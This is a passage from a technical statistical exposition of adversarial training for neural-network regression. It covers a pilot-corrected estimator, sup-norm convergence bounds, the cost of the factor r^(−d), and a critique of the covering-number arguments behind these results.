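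Assuming that the inputs have a density would not fix the method. In the example of the flattened line, the inputs are uniform, yet the line has a lower outcome risk than f* at a radius of only 0.05. If training minimizes the outcome risk, the fitted network cannot converge to f*.

The errors in the two examples have different causes. In the flattened line, the adversary exploits the noise. In the two-point example, the correct answer changes when the input moves, but the training target does not. A full correction has to deal with both causes.

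### What changes if the radius shrinks

Imaizumi's proposition applies when the radius r stays above a positive constant. If r tends to zero as n grows, so do the penalty and the bias. For the flattened line, the error at the endpoints is about √r. Whether the bias then matters depends on its size relative to the random error, and for linear models the answer is known precisely.

Xie and Huo let r = C·n^(−γ) in generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, with a fixed number of inputs. They derive the limiting distribution of the estimated coefficients in three cases:

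- If γ > 1/2, adversarial training has the same limiting distribution as ordinary fitting.
- If γ = 1/2, the bias and the random error are both of order 1/√n.
- If γ < 1/2, the bias dominates, and the error shrinks only at the rate n^(−γ).

In the linear example with γ = 1/2, the fitted slope is approximately 1 − 0.80C/√n plus a normal error with standard deviation 1/√n. At C = 1, the bias raises the mean squared error by about 64 per cent. A fixed radius corresponds to γ = 0, where the bias does not shrink as n grows.

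Their simulations follow this pattern. The model has ten inputs, three of which have nonzero coefficients, and noise with standard deviation 0.1. With 1,000 observations, the distance between the estimated and true coefficients was 0.24 at r = 0.1, 0.050 at r ≈ 0.03 and 0.030 at r = 0.001.

A slope penalty can also be useful. When the adversary may move every coordinate by up to r, the penalty involves the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training and the Lasso gave almost identical coefficients across penalty strengths. Xie and Huo show that adversarial training can recover zero coefficients as exact zeros in the limit only when γ = 1/2, where the bias is as large as the random error. To avoid this compromise, they first fit the model without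 an attack, then let the adversary move coordinates with smaller estimated coefficients further. For γ between 1/2 and 1, this two-step version finds the right zeros and has no bias in the limit.

A recent bound involves the same product of radius, noise and slope. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show that the mean squared error at the observed inputs is at most

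6r · (mean size of the noise) · ‖a‖ + 2r²‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖ is the size of the true coefficient vector. The bound requires r to exceed a threshold that is typically of order 1/√n. Choosing r just above it gives an error of order 1/√n, and a fixed r leaves the bound constant. The threshold does not depend on the noise level. Noisier data need a stronger penalty, and the adversarial penalty strengthens by itself as the residuals grow, so the user can set r without knowing how noisy the data are. The Lasso lacks this property. Thus the dependence on noise that distorts the fit at a fixed radius becomes an advantage when r shrinks.

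These results treat r as a tuning parameter, but a user who expects attacks of a given size may not want to shrink it. With r fixed, adversarial training can still converge, though to the solution of a different problem. For classification, Kim and Kwon (2026) prove in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* that the fitted classifiers approach the most robust classifier for the chosen radius. For regression networks, the rates for shrinking r depend on how steep the network is allowed to be.

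### The corrected estimator

Imaizumi keeps r fixed and changes the training target. First, compute a pilot estimate Ŷ of the regression function by some other method. Then minimise over networks f the quantity

(1/n) · Σᵢ max { (Ŷ(x') − f(x'))² : x' within distance r of Xᵢ }.

The only change from the ordinary criterion is that Ŷ(x') replaces Yᵢ. The pilot averages over many outcomes, so the adversary can no longer exploit the noise in a single one. The criterion also evaluates the pilot at x', so the target changes with the input.

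Suppose first that the pilot is perfect, Ŷ = f*. The criterion is then the sample version of the moving-truth risk, which is zero at f = f* whatever r is. In the linear example its mean is

(1 − a)² · (1 + 2r√(2/π) + r²),

so the best slope is 1 at every radius. The two-point example also works out correctly, since any error at 0.3 or 0.7 now increases the criterion. A real pilot has some error. If it is never more than ζ away from f*, the criterion at f* is at most ζ², so f* comes close to minimising it and does so ever more closely as ζ shrinks.

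Evaluating the pilot at the original input, Ŷ(Xᵢ), would correct only for the noise. The criterion would then approximate the fixed-truth risk. In the linear example the slope would stay at 1 only up to r ≈ 0.80, and training would still fail in the two-point example.

Several methods for linear regression do aim at the fixed-truth risk. Xing and colleagues estimate the true coefficients and the covariance of the inputs by standard methods, put both into the formula for the risk, and minimise it. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) extends this two-stage approach to other kinds of attack and achieves a risk within a factor of about 1.11 of the smallest possible, apart from the error of the first stage. The corrected estimator aims to recover f*, but at a large radius f* is not the linear function that predicts best under attack, so these methods are right to return a different function.

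### What the pilot must satisfy

Imaizumi requires the pilot to be continuous and to have a bounded mean squared sup-norm. The pilot must also converge to f* in the sup-norm, meaning that its expected largest squared error tends to zero. The statistician may compute the pilot from the same observations later used to train the network.

Convergence of the pilot in mean squared error would not be enough. If the pilot had the narrow spike from the earlier example, the adversary could move many inputs onto the spike, and the network could lower its training criterion by reproducing it.

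The simplest pilot is the k-nearest-neighbour average, which estimates f*(x) by the mean outcome of the k observations closest to x. For β up to 1, if k grows like n^(2β/(2β+d)), its squared sup-norm error is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d))·log n, which is the standard rate apart from the logarithm. With a million observations, four inputs and β = 1, this gives k of about 100, the same number of observations as in the best window in the earlier table. The average jumps whenever one neighbour replaces another, so it needs slight smoothing to satisfy the continuity condition.

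For smoother functions, Imaizumi suggests B-splines, which are piecewise polynomials that join smoothly. The pilot is a weighted sum of products of B-splines, where each product has one B-spline per input. The weights have a normal prior, and the pilot is the posterior mean. For any β > 0, its squared sup-norm error converges at the best possible rate, (log n/n)^(2β/(2β+d)). Other methods would also work if they converge in the sup-norm.

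Suppose the pilot meets the conditions, the inputs have a density bounded away from zero, and the network's size is chosen suitably. Then the corrected estimator converges to f* in the sup-norm whenever f* is continuous. Its error bound includes the pilot's error, so one can ask what the network adds.

Imaizumi also compared the methods in simulations with 400 to 1,600 observations, r = 1/8, and three regression functions f*, which had one, two and seven inputs. The sup-norm error of the corrected estimator fell as n grew in nearly all settings. Ordinary adversarial training did as well for some f* but not for others, which is consistent with the theory, since the theory shows only that bad cases exist. Least squares without an attack improved more slowly or not at all.

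The pilot in these simulations averaged only three neighbours at every sample size. This does not satisfy the theory's condition, because averaging three outcomes leaves a third of the noise variance, however large n becomes. With a noise variance of 1, the highest Imaizumi tried, the pilot's typical error is still almost 0.6. The improvement in the simulations is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it.

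## From the empirical adversarial norm to a sup-norm bound

The corrected estimator converges to f*, and Imaizumi bounds the rate in terms of the network's size, its approximation error and the pilot's error. The proof resembles the one for least squares, but adds a final step that turns an average of local maxima into a bound on the largest error anywhere in the cube.

Let D = f̂ − f* be the network's error and U = Ŷ − f* the pilot's error, as functions of the input. Write ‖D‖ₙ for the empirical adversarial norm of D, ‖D‖ₓ for its adversarial norm over fresh inputs, and ‖D‖∞ for its sup-norm. The moving-truth risk is ‖D‖ₓ². Let ζ² be a bound on the mean of ‖U‖∞² over samples. As before, f° is the network closest to f*, and Φ is the approximation error in the sup-norm. The proof bounds ‖D‖ₙ first, then ‖D‖ₓ, and finally ‖D‖∞.

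### The basic inequality

Since f̂ minimises the corrected criterion, it does at least as well there as f°:

‖Ŷ − f̂‖ₙ² ≤ ‖Ŷ − f°‖ₙ².

At any point, Ŷ − f̂ equals U − D, so its square is D² − 2UD + U². For least squares one would simply average these three terms. Here each observation contributes a maximum over its neighbourhood, and the terms may peak at different places. But the maximum of a sum is at least the maximum of its first term minus the largest absolute value of the rest. Applying this on the left, and bounding the right-hand side by (Φ + ‖U‖∞)², gives

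‖D‖ₙ² ≤ average of max 2|U(x')D(x')| + Φ² + 2Φ‖U‖∞ + 2‖U‖∞².

The first term on the right replaces the noise average in the least-squares proof, which was small only because positive and negative noise cancelled. The maximum here is over absolute values, so nothing cancels, but cancellation isn't needed because the pilot's error is already small everywhere. The term is at most 2‖U‖∞‖D‖∞, and its mean over samples is at most 2ζz, where z² is the mean of ‖D‖∞². Imaizumi proves a similar bound with a longer argument that uses a cover and adds log N(δ)/n to ζ².

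### From the observed inputs to fresh ones

So far the argument concerns only points within r of an observed input, and training has fitted the network to exactly those points. Imaizumi's Lemma 10 extends the bound to fresh inputs. If B is a bound on the absolute values of f* and of every network in the class, then

mean of ‖D‖ₓ² ≤ 4 · mean of ‖D‖ₙ² + (800B²·log N(δ) + 4118B²)/n + 32δB + 8δ².

The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of n inputs that were not used in training. The average of the local maxima of D² over this sample has mean ‖D‖ₓ², so the difference between this average and ‖D‖ₙ² measures how far ‖D‖ₙ² understates the risk. The proof then replaces f̂ with the nearest function f_j in a cover, which adds an error that depends on δ. For a fixed f_j, the difference is an average of n independent terms A(X') − A(X), each with mean zero, where A(x) is the largest value of (f_j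 − f*)² within r of x.

Bernstein's inequality bounds such averages. It says that a sum of n independent terms with mean zero, variance v and absolute value at most M exceeds t with probability at most

exp( −t² / (2nv + 2Mt/3) ).

Here M = 4B². The variance is at most 8B²·‖f_j − f*‖ₓ², since A never exceeds 4B² and the mean of A² is therefore at most 4B² times the mean of A. The variance is thus small when f_j is close to f*. Allowing for all N(δ) covering functions at once, and ignoring the cost of the cover, the difference between ‖D‖ₓ² and ‖D‖ₙ² is at most of order

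B‖D‖ₓ·√(log N(δ)/n) + B²·log N(δ)/n.

We then use 2ab ≤ a² + b² to absorb ‖D‖ₓ into the left-hand side. This leaves log N(δ)/n, which explains the form of the lemma. A cruder inequality that used only the bound M would give B²·√(log N(δ)/n). If log N(δ)/n is 0.01 and B = 1, this term is 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the final rate would be slower than the standard one.

The explicit constants are large. With the same figures, 800B²·log N(δ)/n is 8, although the squared difference between two functions with values between −1 and 1 is at most 4. Proofs of this kind are designed to get the right dependence on n, and they leave the constants loose.

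For the covering number, Imaizumi takes δ = 1/n and uses a bound of order (WL)²·log(WL)·log n. The bound comes from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can split into two groups in every possible way. This dimension depends on the architecture and not on the size of the weights, so the weights may be arbitrarily large. Ou and Bölcskei's rounding argument needed a limit on them. The cover measures distance only at n given points, which may not be enough when an adversary can move those points.

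### From the adversarial norm to the largest error

Let x* be the point where |D| is largest. If a fresh input X falls within r of x*, the adversary can move it there and cause the squared error ‖D‖∞². Counting only these inputs,

‖D‖ₓ² ≥ ‖D‖∞² · P(X lies within r of x*).

By assumption, the input density is at least some c > 0 on the whole cube, so this probability is at least c times the volume of the part of the ball that lies inside the cube. The least favourable place for x* is a corner. If the adversary may move every coordinate by up to r, the part inside the cube is then a smaller cube of side r, with volume r^d. This gives Imaizumi's Lemma 9:

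‖D‖∞² ≤ (1/c)·r^(−d)·‖D‖ₓ².

If r limits the Euclidean distance instead, the same inequality holds with a larger constant, because a ball of radius r has less volume than a cube of side 2r. With seven inputs, the constant is about 27 times larger.

The lemma is nearly exact when the error is a very narrow spike at a corner, because the adversarial norm then comes almost entirely from inputs close enough for a perturbation to reach the spike. If the error has a spike, however narrow, the adversarial risk is at least c·r^d times the spike's squared height, so adversarial training can control the sup-norm when least squares does not.

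Combining the three steps gives an inequality with the unknown z on both sides:

z² ≤ a·z + b,

where a is of order r^(−d)·ζ, and b is of order r^(−d)·(log N(1/n)/n + Φ² + ζ²). Since a·z ≤ z²/2 + a²/2, it follows that z² ≤ a² + 2b. Squaring a produces r^(−2d)·ζ², so the pilot's error carries twice the power of 1/r that the other terms do. Imaizumi's own bound on the cross term also puts log N/n into a, which would give the complexity term the power r^(−2d) as well. The direct bound 2ζz avoids this and yields the powers that the paper's theorem states.

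### The theorem and the size of the network

For β-smooth functions, the approximation error is of order (WL)^(−2β/d) up to logarithms. Substituting it gives Imaizumi's Theorem 3. For all sufficiently large n,

mean of ‖f̂ − f*‖∞² ≤ C·r^(−d)·[ (WL)²·log(WL)·log n / n + (WL)^(−4β/d) + r^(−d)·ζ² ],

where C does not depend on n, r or the size of the network. The complexity term grows with the network, the approximation term shrinks with it, and the pilot term does not depend on it.

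Ignoring logarithms, the first two terms are equal when WL is of order n^(d/(4β+2d)), and both then have the standard rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)). For example, with β = 1, two inputs (d = 2) and n = 10,000, WL is 10, and both (WL)²/n and (WL)^(−4β/d) are 0.01. The statement of Corollary 4 instead has WL of order n^(2β/(2β+d)), but its proof uses the correct exponent. In this example, the exponent in the statement would make WL equal to 100 and (WL)²/n equal to 1.

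If the pilot's squared sup-norm error also has the standard rate up to logarithmic factors, so does the bound for the network. The corrected estimator is then optimal up to logarithmic factors, by Stone's lower bound. The same bound holds for attacks of any radius, not only the r used in training, because the moving-truth risk never exceeds the squared sup-norm error.

At this sample size, the logarithmic factor log(WL)·log n is about 21, which raises the complexity term from 0.01 to 0.21. With every constant set to 1, the B-spline pilot's squared error is about 0.03.

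### What the factor r^(−d) costs

Imaizumi keeps r above a fixed positive constant, so r^(−d) does not change the rate in n, but it can still make the bound too large to be useful. At r = 1/8, the radius in the paper's simulations, the factor is 8 for d = 1, 64 for d = 2 and about 2.1 million for d = 7. For β = 1, the table gives the sample size at which the standard rate, multiplied by each power of 1/r, falls to 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

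| Inputs d | r^(−d) at r = 1/8 | n for r^(−d) · rate = 1 | n for r^(−2d) · rate = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 23 | 512 |
| 2 | 64 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 7 | 2.1 million | 3 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^56 |

If f* and the networks take values between −1 and 1, the squared error is at most 4. With two inputs and 10,000 observations, the pilot term alone is about 4,096 × 0.03, or 124. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about five trillion observations. With seven inputs, no conceivable sample would be large enough to make the theorem informative at this radius.

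Training against a stronger adversary gives a better sup-norm bound. If the adversary could move each coordinate by 1, it could reach every point of the cube from every input, so the adversarial norm would equal the sup-norm and r^(−d) would be 1. The factor r^(−d) therefore comes from bounding the error everywhere with an adversary that can search only near each input, not from robustness itself. A statistician who wants sup-norm accuracy could train with a larger r than any attack they expect, although the inner loop would then have to search a larger region for the worst point.

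The first two steps are enough if only attacks of radius r matter. The cross term in the basic inequality is also at most 2‖U‖∞‖D‖ₙ, because the average of the local maxima of |D| cannot exceed the root of the average of their squares. This bound doesn't involve ‖D‖∞, so the moving-truth risk is at most of order log N(1/n)/n + Φ² + ζ², without any power of 1/r.

### Rougher functions and other losses

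Besov classes can describe functions that are smooth in most places and rough in a few. They measure smoothness as an average over the cube, and a parameter p sets how much the roughest places count. At p = ∞ these places count fully, and the class is close to a Hölder class. For smaller p, the function may have a few sharp features. Imaizumi proves that the corrected estimator keeps the standard rate for these functions, up to logarithms and for every p, if β > d/p and the pilot has this rate in the sup-norm. The result uses sparse networks with bounded weights.

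For finite p, however, no pilot can meet that condition over the whole class. With one input variable, a bump of width h in a β-smooth Hölder function can have height at most of order h^β. In a Besov class, a single bump can have height of order h^β', where β' = β − 1/p, because it occupies only a small part of the interval. An estimator can find such a bump among 1/h possible places only if n·h^(2β'+1) is at least of order log n, so it misses narrower bumps. The squared sup-norm error therefore cannot fall faster than n^(−2β'/(2β'+1)), up to logarithms. *Heavy-tailed and Horseshoe priors for regression and sparse Besov rates* (Agapiou, Castillo and Egels, 2025) gives this rate for the Gaussian white noise model, an idealised form of regression. With β = 2, p = 1 and a million observations, this rate is 0.0001, while the standard rate is 0.000016. The limit applies to every estimator, including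 the corrected network, so Imaizumi's result cannot establish the standard rate over the whole class unless p is infinite.

Imaizumi also replaces the squared loss with losses that grow more slowly, such as the absolute loss, which statisticians prefer when the noise has heavy tails. If the loss is at least a constant times |Ŷ − f|^q, the squared sup-norm error is of order

r^(−2d/q) · n^(−β/(q(β+d))),

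again up to logarithms. This result requires a pilot that is independent of the training data, which one can arrange by splitting the sample in two. For the absolute loss q is 1, and with β = 1, two inputs and 10,000 observations, the power of n is 0.046 instead of 0.01. The proof loses speed in the second step, where its complexity term has √n in the denominator instead of n.

An extreme outcome enters the corrected criterion only through the pilot, so changing the loss alone does not protect against heavy-tailed noise. The pilot has to be robust, for instance by taking a median of neighbouring outcomes instead of a mean.

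### Does the pilot do the statistical work?

The same point raises a more general objection to the theorem, which assumes a pilot that already estimates f* at the best possible sup-norm rate and concludes that the network does too. So one could use the pilot as the estimator and skip the training. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, list the need for such a pilot among the main limitations of current theory on the sup-norm error of ReLU networks.

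A short check, which is not in Imaizumi's paper, shows how far the objection goes. The empirical adversarial norm obeys the triangle inequality. Together with the fact that f̂ minimises ‖Ŷ − f‖ₙ, this gives

‖D‖ₙ ≤ ‖f̂ − Ŷ‖ₙ + ‖U‖ₙ ≤ ‖f° − Ŷ‖ₙ + ‖U‖ₙ ≤ Φ + 2‖U‖∞.

This holds for every sample, and neither the noise nor the number of networks in the class enters it.

To reach the sup-norm, divide the cube into cells of side r, and suppose the adversary may move each coordinate by up to r. From any input, the adversary can then reach every point in the same cell. Suppose also that inputs are uniform and that each cell holds at least half of its expected share of the sample. The cell that contains the worst point then holds at least a fraction r^d/2 of the observations, and the adversary can move all of them to that point. Hence

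‖D‖∞² ≤ 2r^(−d)·(Φ + 2‖U‖∞)².

With two inputs, r = 1/8 and 10,000 observations, there are 64 cells with about 156 observations each. By a standard tail bound, the probability that any cell holds fewer than half that number is below one in a million.

Compared with Theorem 3, this bound has no complexity term, and the pilot's error is multiplied by r^(−d) instead of r^(−2d). The complexity term adds little even when r is small. Theorem 3 is informative only if n·r^d, the expected number of observations per cell, is large compared with (WL)²·log(WL)·log n. In that case the cells are very likely to be well filled, and the shorter argument applies. A larger network then only reduces Φ, so its size need not be balanced against the sample size. Least squares requires that balance because a large network can fit the noise in the outcomes, whereas the only noise in the corrected criterion is what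 remains in the pilot.

The same reasoning also shows what a very large network learns. If some network lies within ψ of the pilot everywhere, then ‖f̂ − Ŷ‖ₙ ≤ ψ, and on the same well-filled cells

‖D‖∞ ≤ ‖U‖∞ + ψ·√(2r^(−d)).

Because the pilot is continuous, ψ tends to zero as the network grows. The trained network then reproduces the pilot, including its errors. So the objection is right about the theorem, in which the pilot removes the noise and the network contributes only an approximation error.

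Relying on a pilot also has a drawback. A nearest-neighbour or general spline pilot cannot exploit a compositional f* the way Schmidt-Hieber's least-squares networks do, and its error ζ² stays in the bound however well the network suits f*. Training may also be unnecessary for robustness. Peng and Yang construct a local averaging estimator that uses no network and is minimax optimal under attack, and they leave open whether adversarial training is optimal too. They also conjecture that some local estimators with the best sup-norm rate are already optimal against attacks, which suggests that certain pilots would be adequate defences on their own.

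A very small mean squared error does not guarantee that a network is accurate in sup-norm. Ding and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks fitted by least squares, with uniform inputs, bounded noise and an f* of smoothness at least 2. For networks within a certain range of widths and depths, the worst-case mean sup-norm error is at least of order n^(−1/(d+1)), however smooth f* is, even though the fitted networks share a bound on their Lipschitz constants. If all constants are set to 1, then with eight inputs, β = 4 and a million observations, the squared sup-norm error is at least 0.046, while the same networks can have a mean squared error of 0.001. The best possible squared sup-norm error is about 0.004.

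The reason is that a ReLU network can have a spike with straight sides. A spike of height u with slope at most 1 is about u wide in every direction, so it fills a fraction of order u^d of the cube and adds about u^(d+2) to the mean squared error. Even a mean squared error of 1/n allows a spike of height n^(−1/(d+2)), which is 0.25 in this example.

Simulations by Ding and colleagues show a similar gap. They fitted ReLU networks to data with eight inputs and heavy-tailed noise, using the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. In one typical setting, increasing the sample from 512 to 2,048 observations reduced the root mean squared error by 58 per cent, from 0.70 to 0.29, but reduced the sup-norm error by only 34 per cent, from 2.15 to 1.42.

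Even if the pilot's values replaced the outcomes at the observed inputs, a large network could match the pilot at all n inputs and still have spikes between them. The attack prevents this because the neighbourhoods of the observed inputs together cover the cube, so the criterion penalises a spike wherever it is. Adversarial training thus transfers the pilot's accuracy to the network. This is useful when the final product needs to be a network, for example because a nearest-neighbour average has to keep the whole sample and search it for every prediction.

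Sup-norm convergence is also possible without a pilot or an attack. Ding and colleagues also study networks that replace the ReLU with a smooth activation function, such as the SiLU, z/(1 + e^(−z)). They impose fixed bounds on the networks' derivatives of every order, which rules out sharp spikes. Ordinary least squares then converges in the sup-norm. For light-tailed noise and a general β-smooth function, the squared error is of order n^(−β/(β+d)), up to logarithmic factors and a slight loss in the exponent. In the example with eight inputs, this is about 0.01, which is better than the guarantee for least squares with ReLU networks but worse than the best possible rate. For a sum of eight one-variable functions with β = 4, it falls to about 0.00002, far below the 0.004 that a general spline pilot achieves.

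Whether adversarial training can improve on its pilot remains open. The theorem cannot show an improvement, because its bound is never smaller than the pilot's own. Imaizumi's simulations with a three-neighbour pilot suggest that one may be possible. A network too small to reproduce the pilot's noise would have to average some of it out, but proving this would require a complexity term that the present theorem does not need.

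## Covering numbers when the loss is a worst case

Any bound for adversarial training without a pilot needs a complexity term, and so would a proof that a trained network improves on its pilot. This term depends on a covering number, which is defined using a distance between functions. A distance that is adequate for least squares can be too weak when an adversary moves the inputs.

### Agreement at the sample points

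Least squares evaluates a network only at the n observed inputs. Proofs that extend a bound to fresh inputs add a hypothetical second sample of n points, but even then the cover has to be accurate at only 2n points.

Covers at fixed points are small because of the pseudo-dimension, which adapts the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension to functions with real values. It is the largest number of points, each with its own threshold, for which the class contains a function realising every pattern of "above" and "below". For ReLU networks it is at most of order W²L²·log(WL). If a class has pseudo-dimension P and values in an interval of length B, its covering number at m ≥ P fixed points is at most

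(e·m·B/(δP))^P.

For P = 1,000, a million points, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm of this number is about 12,500. The size of the weights does not matter, because a steep stretch of the function between two points does not affect its values at those points.

Suppose a network is zero except for the narrow spike of the earlier example, and the spike lies between two observed inputs. A cover at the sample points may use the zero function to represent this network, even though an adversary can move many of the inputs onto the peak. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, give this as the reason that covers at the sample points do not control the adversarial risk.

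A cover in the sup-norm does control it. Suppose f and g differ by at most δ everywhere, and the loss changes by at most λ times the change in the prediction. Two maxima over the same set differ by at most the largest difference between the functions, so

|max loss(f(x'), y) − max loss(g(x'), y)| ≤ λδ,

where both maxima run over the points x' within r of x. A sup-norm cover of the networks is therefore also a cover of their worst-case losses, at any radius. The squared loss satisfies the condition if predictions and outcomes are bounded.

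### Steep ramps

Sup-norm covers need some limit on how steep the networks can be. Consider the function

max(s(x − t), 0) − max(s(x − t) − 1, 0),

which a ReLU network with two hidden units can compute. It is zero up to t, rises with slope s to 1, and stays there. Take M such ramps with slope M, starting at 0, 1/M, 2/M and so on. Where one ramp reaches 1, all the later ones are still zero, so any two of them are at sup-norm distance 1. If δ is below 1/2, no function lies within δ of two ramps, and a cover needs at least M functions. With unbounded weights M can be as large as one likes, so the sup-norm covering number is infinite, although the networks are tiny and their values stay between 0 and 1.

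The same ramps are easy to cover at n fixed points. Ramps with none of the points on their slope take only the values 0 and 1 at those points, and together they produce only n + 1 different patterns. Ramps with points on their slope add more patterns, but the covering number remains polynomial in n and 1/δ.

If the slope is at most s, only about s of these ramps fit side by side, and they add only log s to the logarithm of the covering number. Even a very loose limit on the slope therefore makes the covering number finite, with only a modest increase in its logarithm.

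### The cover in Lemma 10

Imaizumi's Lemma 10 is the step from the observed inputs to fresh ones. Its proof replaces f̂ with the nearest function f_j in a cover and then applies Bernstein's inequality to each f_j. The function f_j must be close to f̂ wherever the adversary can move an observed or a fresh input. The cover also cannot depend on the sample, because Bernstein's inequality applies to functions fixed in advance. A sup-norm cover meets both requirements.

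The proof in effect requires a sup-norm cover. Imaizumi assumes that the root mean squared difference between f̂ and the nearest f_j, maximized over all choices of n points, is at most δ. All n points may coincide where the two functions differ most, so this maximum is the sup-norm distance.

The covering number in the lemma's bound is defined by finding the size of the smallest cover for each choice of n points separately, then taking the largest of these sizes. Lemma 16 in the same paper bounds the cover for one choice of points and supplies the order W²L²·log(WL)·log n. Since the pseudo-dimension bound is the same for all choices, Lemma 16 also bounds the covering number as defined, but it does not provide one cover that works for all choices at once. For the ramps, each choice of points has a small cover, but any cover that works for all choices is infinite. Imaizumi's network class has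 no limit on the weights, so it contains the ramps.

The gap is substantive. The proof uses only the continuity and boundedness of the functions and the size of the cover, so if it were valid, it would apply to any class with those properties, but the conclusion is false for some of these classes. For example, let X take 200,000 well-separated values with equal probability, and let f* = 0. For every subset A of these values, let f_A have one very narrow spike of height 1 within r of each value in A and be zero elsewhere. Place the spikes so that no two overlap, even those of different functions. Any n points then lie in the spikes of at most n functions, so n + 1 functions are enough for a cover. Draw 20,000 observations, let the pilot be perfect, and let A contain all the values that did not occur. Then f_A has a training criterion of zero, so it is a minimiser, but its moving-truth risk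 is at least 0.9. With B = 1 and δ = 1/n, the right-hand side of Lemma 10 is only about 0.6.

ReLU networks of a fixed size cannot behave like this class on arbitrarily many inputs. Replacing f* with a close polynomial turns the statement "some point within r of x has a squared error above t" into finitely many polynomial inequalities in the weights, x, t and the moved point. A theorem of Tarski converts these into inequalities without the moved point, and sets described in this way have finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. Some version of Lemma 10 therefore holds for ReLU networks even with unbounded weights, though possibly with a larger complexity term.

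The objection concerns the proof and does not refute Imaizumi's main theorem. For a fixed radius and large n, the previous section's argument, which uses no covers, gives the same rate. However, the bound on the moving-truth risk that has no power of 1/r depends on Lemma 10 and needs a valid cover. Imaizumi's proofs for the empirical adversarial norm and for general losses choose f_j in the same way, but the first does not need a cover because the direct bound on the cross term replaces it.

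The result for Besov classes does not have this problem. In that result, Imaizumi caps the size of the networks' weights at a power of n and uses a sup-norm cover to bound the covering number.

### Sup-norm covers for bounded weights

The same limit repairs the result for Hölder classes. Let S now stand for the number of parameters, which is at most of order W²L, and let every weight and shift lie between −b and b, with b at least 1. Ou and Bölcskei's rounding argument for weights of size at most 1 carries over. Since each layer can now magnify rounding errors by a further factor of b,

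log N(δ) is at most of order S·(L·log(bW) + log(1/δ)).

If b is a power of n and δ = 1/n, this is of order W²L²·log(nW), which is no worse than the bound in Lemma 16. The rate in Imaizumi's theorem then stays the same up to logarithmic factors.

The network f° closest to f* must also satisfy the weight limit. The limit is not a serious obstacle, since Deng and colleagues note that the classical constructions reach an approximation error Φ with weights that grow as a power of 1/Φ. At the best network size, Φ is a power of 1/n, so the weights grow only as a power of n. In a deep network, one can also spread a large weight over many layers without changing the function, so that every weight stays below a constant.

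This is possible because of a symmetry of the ReLU. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden unit, and its shift, by a positive number c multiplies the unit's output by c. Dividing the weights out of the unit by c then restores the original function. A grid over all S parameters therefore counts many functions more than once. Each hidden unit has one redundant direction of this kind, and reordering the units in a layer does not change the function either. Deng and colleagues use both facts. For L hidden layers of widths W₁, …, W_L on the unit cube, they prove that

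N(δ) ≤ (1/G) · [12(L + 1)·(2b)^(L+2)·d·W₁⋯W_L / δ]^(S−H) for δ up to 2b,

where H is the number of hidden units and G = W₁!⋯W_L! is the number of ways to reorder them. Earlier sup-norm bounds had the exponent S, and a 2024 bound by Shen had the exponent S together with the division by G.

Deng and colleagues show that the exponent S − H cannot be smaller in general by proving a lower bound with the same exponent for networks of any depth whose hidden layers have at least two units. They also show that dividing by G gives the correct order for one hidden layer. Whether it does for deeper networks depends on whether almost every function in the class determines its parameters up to rescaling and reordering, which is an open question. Networks whose activation function has two or more kinks generally lack the rescaling symmetry, and Deng and colleagues' upper bound for them has the full exponent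 S.

The reductions in the bound are considerable for small networks. A network with one input and one hidden layer of 128 units has S = 385 and H = 128. With b = 1 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm of the bound is about 3,290, compared with 5,170 with the reordering alone. The reductions almost disappear in large networks. With ten inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 units, the exponent falls by about 1 per cent, and dividing by G reduces the logarithm by another 0.06 per cent. These reductions do not change the rate in n.

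Because the cover is in the sup-norm, it also applies to adversarial training. Deng and colleagues conclude that for a bounded Lipschitz loss, the trained network's adversarial risk exceeds the smallest in the network class by at most a constant times

(√(log N(δ₀)) + √(S − H)) / √n,

where δ₀ is a fixed tolerance set by the loss and log N stands for its upper bound. The radius r does not appear. For the network with 128 hidden units and a loss between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant 1, the bound is about 3 at a million observations, which is useless. It reaches 0.1 at about 900 million. The comparison is also only with other networks of the same size, so the bound does not include the approximation error.

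### A grid of perturbations

The other approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant instead of its weights. Liu and colleagues use it for the outcome risk and credit the idea to Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022). The approach replaces the infinitely many perturbations with a finite grid, so the worst-case loss again depends on finitely many values of the network.

Let every network in the class have Lipschitz constant at most K. Choose M perturbations so that every perturbation the adversary can make is within τ of one of them. The argument then has three steps.

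1. Restrict the adversary to the M chosen perturbations. The true worst perturbation is within τ of one of these, and the prediction changes by at most Kτ between the two. The restriction therefore lowers the worst-case loss by at most λKτ.
2. The restricted loss depends only on the network's values at the nM points obtained by adding each chosen perturbation to each observed input. If two networks differ by at most δ at all of these points, their restricted losses differ by at most λδ.
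3. Cover the class at these nM fixed points, using the pseudo-dimension. The logarithm of the covering number is at most of order W²L²·log(WL)·log(nM/δ).

The bound depends on the size of the enlarged sample only through its logarithm. Suppose there are ten inputs, r = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, and the adversary may move each coordinate by up to r. The ten values −0.09, −0.07, …, 0.09 are enough for one coordinate, so M = 10^10 and log M ≈ 23. A grid with spacing 0.01, including both ends, would have 21 values per coordinate and about 1.7 × 10^13 points, but the logarithm would rise only to about 30. With a million observations and δ = 10^(−6), using the coarser grid raises the last factor in the covering bound from log(n/δ) ≈ 28 to log(nM/δ) ≈ 51, so the complexity term less than doubles even with 10^10 copies of each observation.

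The number of inputs, d, still matters because log M is of order d·log(r/τ). With 100 inputs, log M is about 230, and the same factor is about nine times as large as without an attack. Liu and colleagues choose τ of order r/n, which makes the error from the first step of order Kr/n and log M of order d·log n.

The argument needs the Lipschitz condition to rule out spikes between the grid points, which a steep network could have. The condition is not enough by itself, because the class of all Lipschitz functions with K = 1 and ten inputs has a log covering number of order 10^10 at δ = 0.1. The argument also needs the network's architecture to limit the number of patterns at the grid points.

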